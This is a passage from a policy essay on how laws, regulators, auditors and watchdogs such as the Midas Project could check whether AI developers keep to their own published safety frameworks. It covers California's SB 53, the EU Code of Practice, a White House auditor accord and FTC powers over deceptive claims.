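Gallagher thinks developers shouldn't write the standards either. An auditor who checks a company against an easy standard will report that the company passed. In financial reporting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for American companies and a federal regulator oversees it. The analogy is useful but makes AI seem more mature than it is, since merchants had kept accounts for centuries before anyone standardised them. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has argued that AI changes too fast for officials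 to define good technical standards. As a compromise, governments could set the outcomes and a minimum level of protection, and others could work out the methods.

### Moving a power outside the company

Several laws and projects already shift some of this control or would shift it. The table shows which power each affects and which earlier tests it would make more precise.

| Device | Power affected | Test it would sharpen |
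|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: duty to follow the framework | Interpretation, since a court can disagree with the company | Conduct |
| SB 53: justification of material changes | Amendment, which the company must explain | Stated reasons |
| EU Code of Practice: changelog and updates to the AI Office | Amendment, which a regulator can follow | Text, reasons and timing |
| Zhu's duty to list every material change | Amendment, which readers could trace line by line | Text |
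| The Midas Project's monitoring | Interpretation and triggers, on which it publishes a rival view | Text and conduct |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Judging whether safeguards work | Conduct, and perhaps competitor clauses |
| The Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive claims | Interpretation of what a company told its customers | Stated reasons and conduct |

SB 53 leaves the content of a safety framework to the developer. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering subjects such as thresholds, safeguards and internal use. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear when a developer has violated its own framework.

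*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI broke the law at least three times. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and pointed to its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

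The attorney general can now take the question to court, whereas OpenAI's view would have been final under a purely voluntary framework. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena in an investigation that began with the Hugging Face break-in, and mentioned wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law. The investigation may never address the missing tiers, but a ruling on them would provide an outside precedent, which these frameworks lack.

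The duty to justify a material change within 30 days is weaker. If it had applied to Anthropic's insider footnote in May 2025, the explanation would have been due about three weeks after Claude Opus 4 went on sale. A less noticed clause, which requires the framework to describe "any criteria that trigger updates", could help more, because outsiders could compare a company's later reason for a change with one it had named beforehand. But the word "any" seems to allow a company to have no such criteria.

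As Zhu describes it, the EU Code requires companies that sign it to assess their frameworks at least once a year, write a changelog stating how and why each update changed the text, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The office can therefore compare the dates of every revision and the company's launches, and it already has the information to calculate each signatory's silent revision rate. But a company could meet the changelog requirement with a line such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive", which doesn't identify the safeguard that was removed.

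Zhu would require the developer to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu found no drop in unannounced changes after SB 53 took effect, which modestly supports requiring a list as well as a justification. The list also becomes more important as auditors arrive, because an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced weakening as the new baseline. The developer would still decide which changes were material and could leave one out by calling it a clarification, but requiring a redline alongside the list would let readers catch that.

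Until regulators do this work, much of it falls to the Midas Project, which logs edits to companies' policies, including unannounced ones, on a site called Watchtower. It can't compel anyone to answer, and its reports describe each dispute from an advocate's point of view, but good records can still help regulators decide what to investigate.

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the other three. The accord created no legal requirements, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

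The auditors could become the most useful outsiders, since they might see whether safeguards work before a launch. A firm that audited several developers could also compare protections that rivals normally hide, which is the information needed to apply OpenAI's competitor clause. But the auditors' task is to assess controls, not to check whether a company has kept to its published framework. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January, with no deadline for finishing the audits. Each company can therefore choose its auditor before it settles the standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in strict accreditation,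 but the question is fair because an auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason to be lenient.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has long applied this power to privacy policies, which companies also write for themselves. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data collected under the old ones, and the company settled. A similar principle for safety frameworks would keep the old text in force for models already in testing. The comparison is limited because parents gave Gateway their data under its promise, whereas few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's rules on biological weapons. An openly announced change is also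 hard to call deceptive, so the FTC's power applies mainly to false claims of compliance.

None of these mechanisms gives an outsider a veto over amendments. A company that expects an awkward audit or lawsuit can still rewrite the rule for its next model, as long as it publishes the new text and explains the change.

### Whether enforceable promises shrink

A legal duty to keep promises gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. OpenAI also has one document for regulators and another that it calls its foundation. Microsoft's changelog showed that the company had reduced a six-monthly commitment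 to once a year, the minimum regulators required.

Fear of the fine alone can't explain this. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, and the maximum penalty for one violation is about 1/730,000 of that. Lawyers may worry more about private lawsuits, or about an official finding that critics could cite. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about compliance but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This makes vague promises safer than exact ones, because they have more reasonable interpretations.

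Other evidence points the opposite way. Zhu classified 78% of the changes to existing commitments as weakenings in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 72% in those after, so the law brought no visible rush to weaken commitments. Zhu also found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from the voluntary policy to the compliance document. Zhu counts this as a weakening, but if the wording survived, the move may have given those commitments legal force for the first time. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

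A framework with fewer promises can also protect people better. Suppose a company voluntarily promises strict safeguards for ten kinds of danger but has only a 30% chance of keeping each promise when it becomes costly. On average, it will keep three. If a law leads it to promise only four, with a 90% chance of keeping each, it will keep 3.6 on average. These numbers are invented and show only that the number of promises in a framework is a poor measure of protection. The result would reverse if the company dropped the most important promises first.

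The pressure to promise less differs between the devices. It is probably strongest under SB 53's duty to comply and the FTC's power, because both penalise a company for not keeping to what it has said. Auditors also create some pressure, since a company that writes its own minimum standards has a reason to choose ones it can pass. The Midas Project's monitoring embarrasses companies that made checkable promises more than those that made none. Under a duty to list or justify changes, a company can still promise what it likes at the start, though it might avoid detailed commitments because it would have to report dropping them.

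Mengesha proposes counteracting this with rewards. Companies would file dated if-then plans in a registry run by a public authority, and those with better plans could receive government contracts or access to public computing resources. A company could also post a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to act when its trigger was met. Someone independent would have to judge whether the trigger had been met, because otherwise the company could keep its bond by denying it.

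Minimum requirements are the more direct remedy, and Ziosi treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. The EU Code already requires some content, which is why OpenAI's document for regulators covers harmful manipulation. That document attaches safeguards to each risk tier, but Forlini reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for its major new models by mid-September. Outsiders therefore could not tell which safeguards applied to which model.
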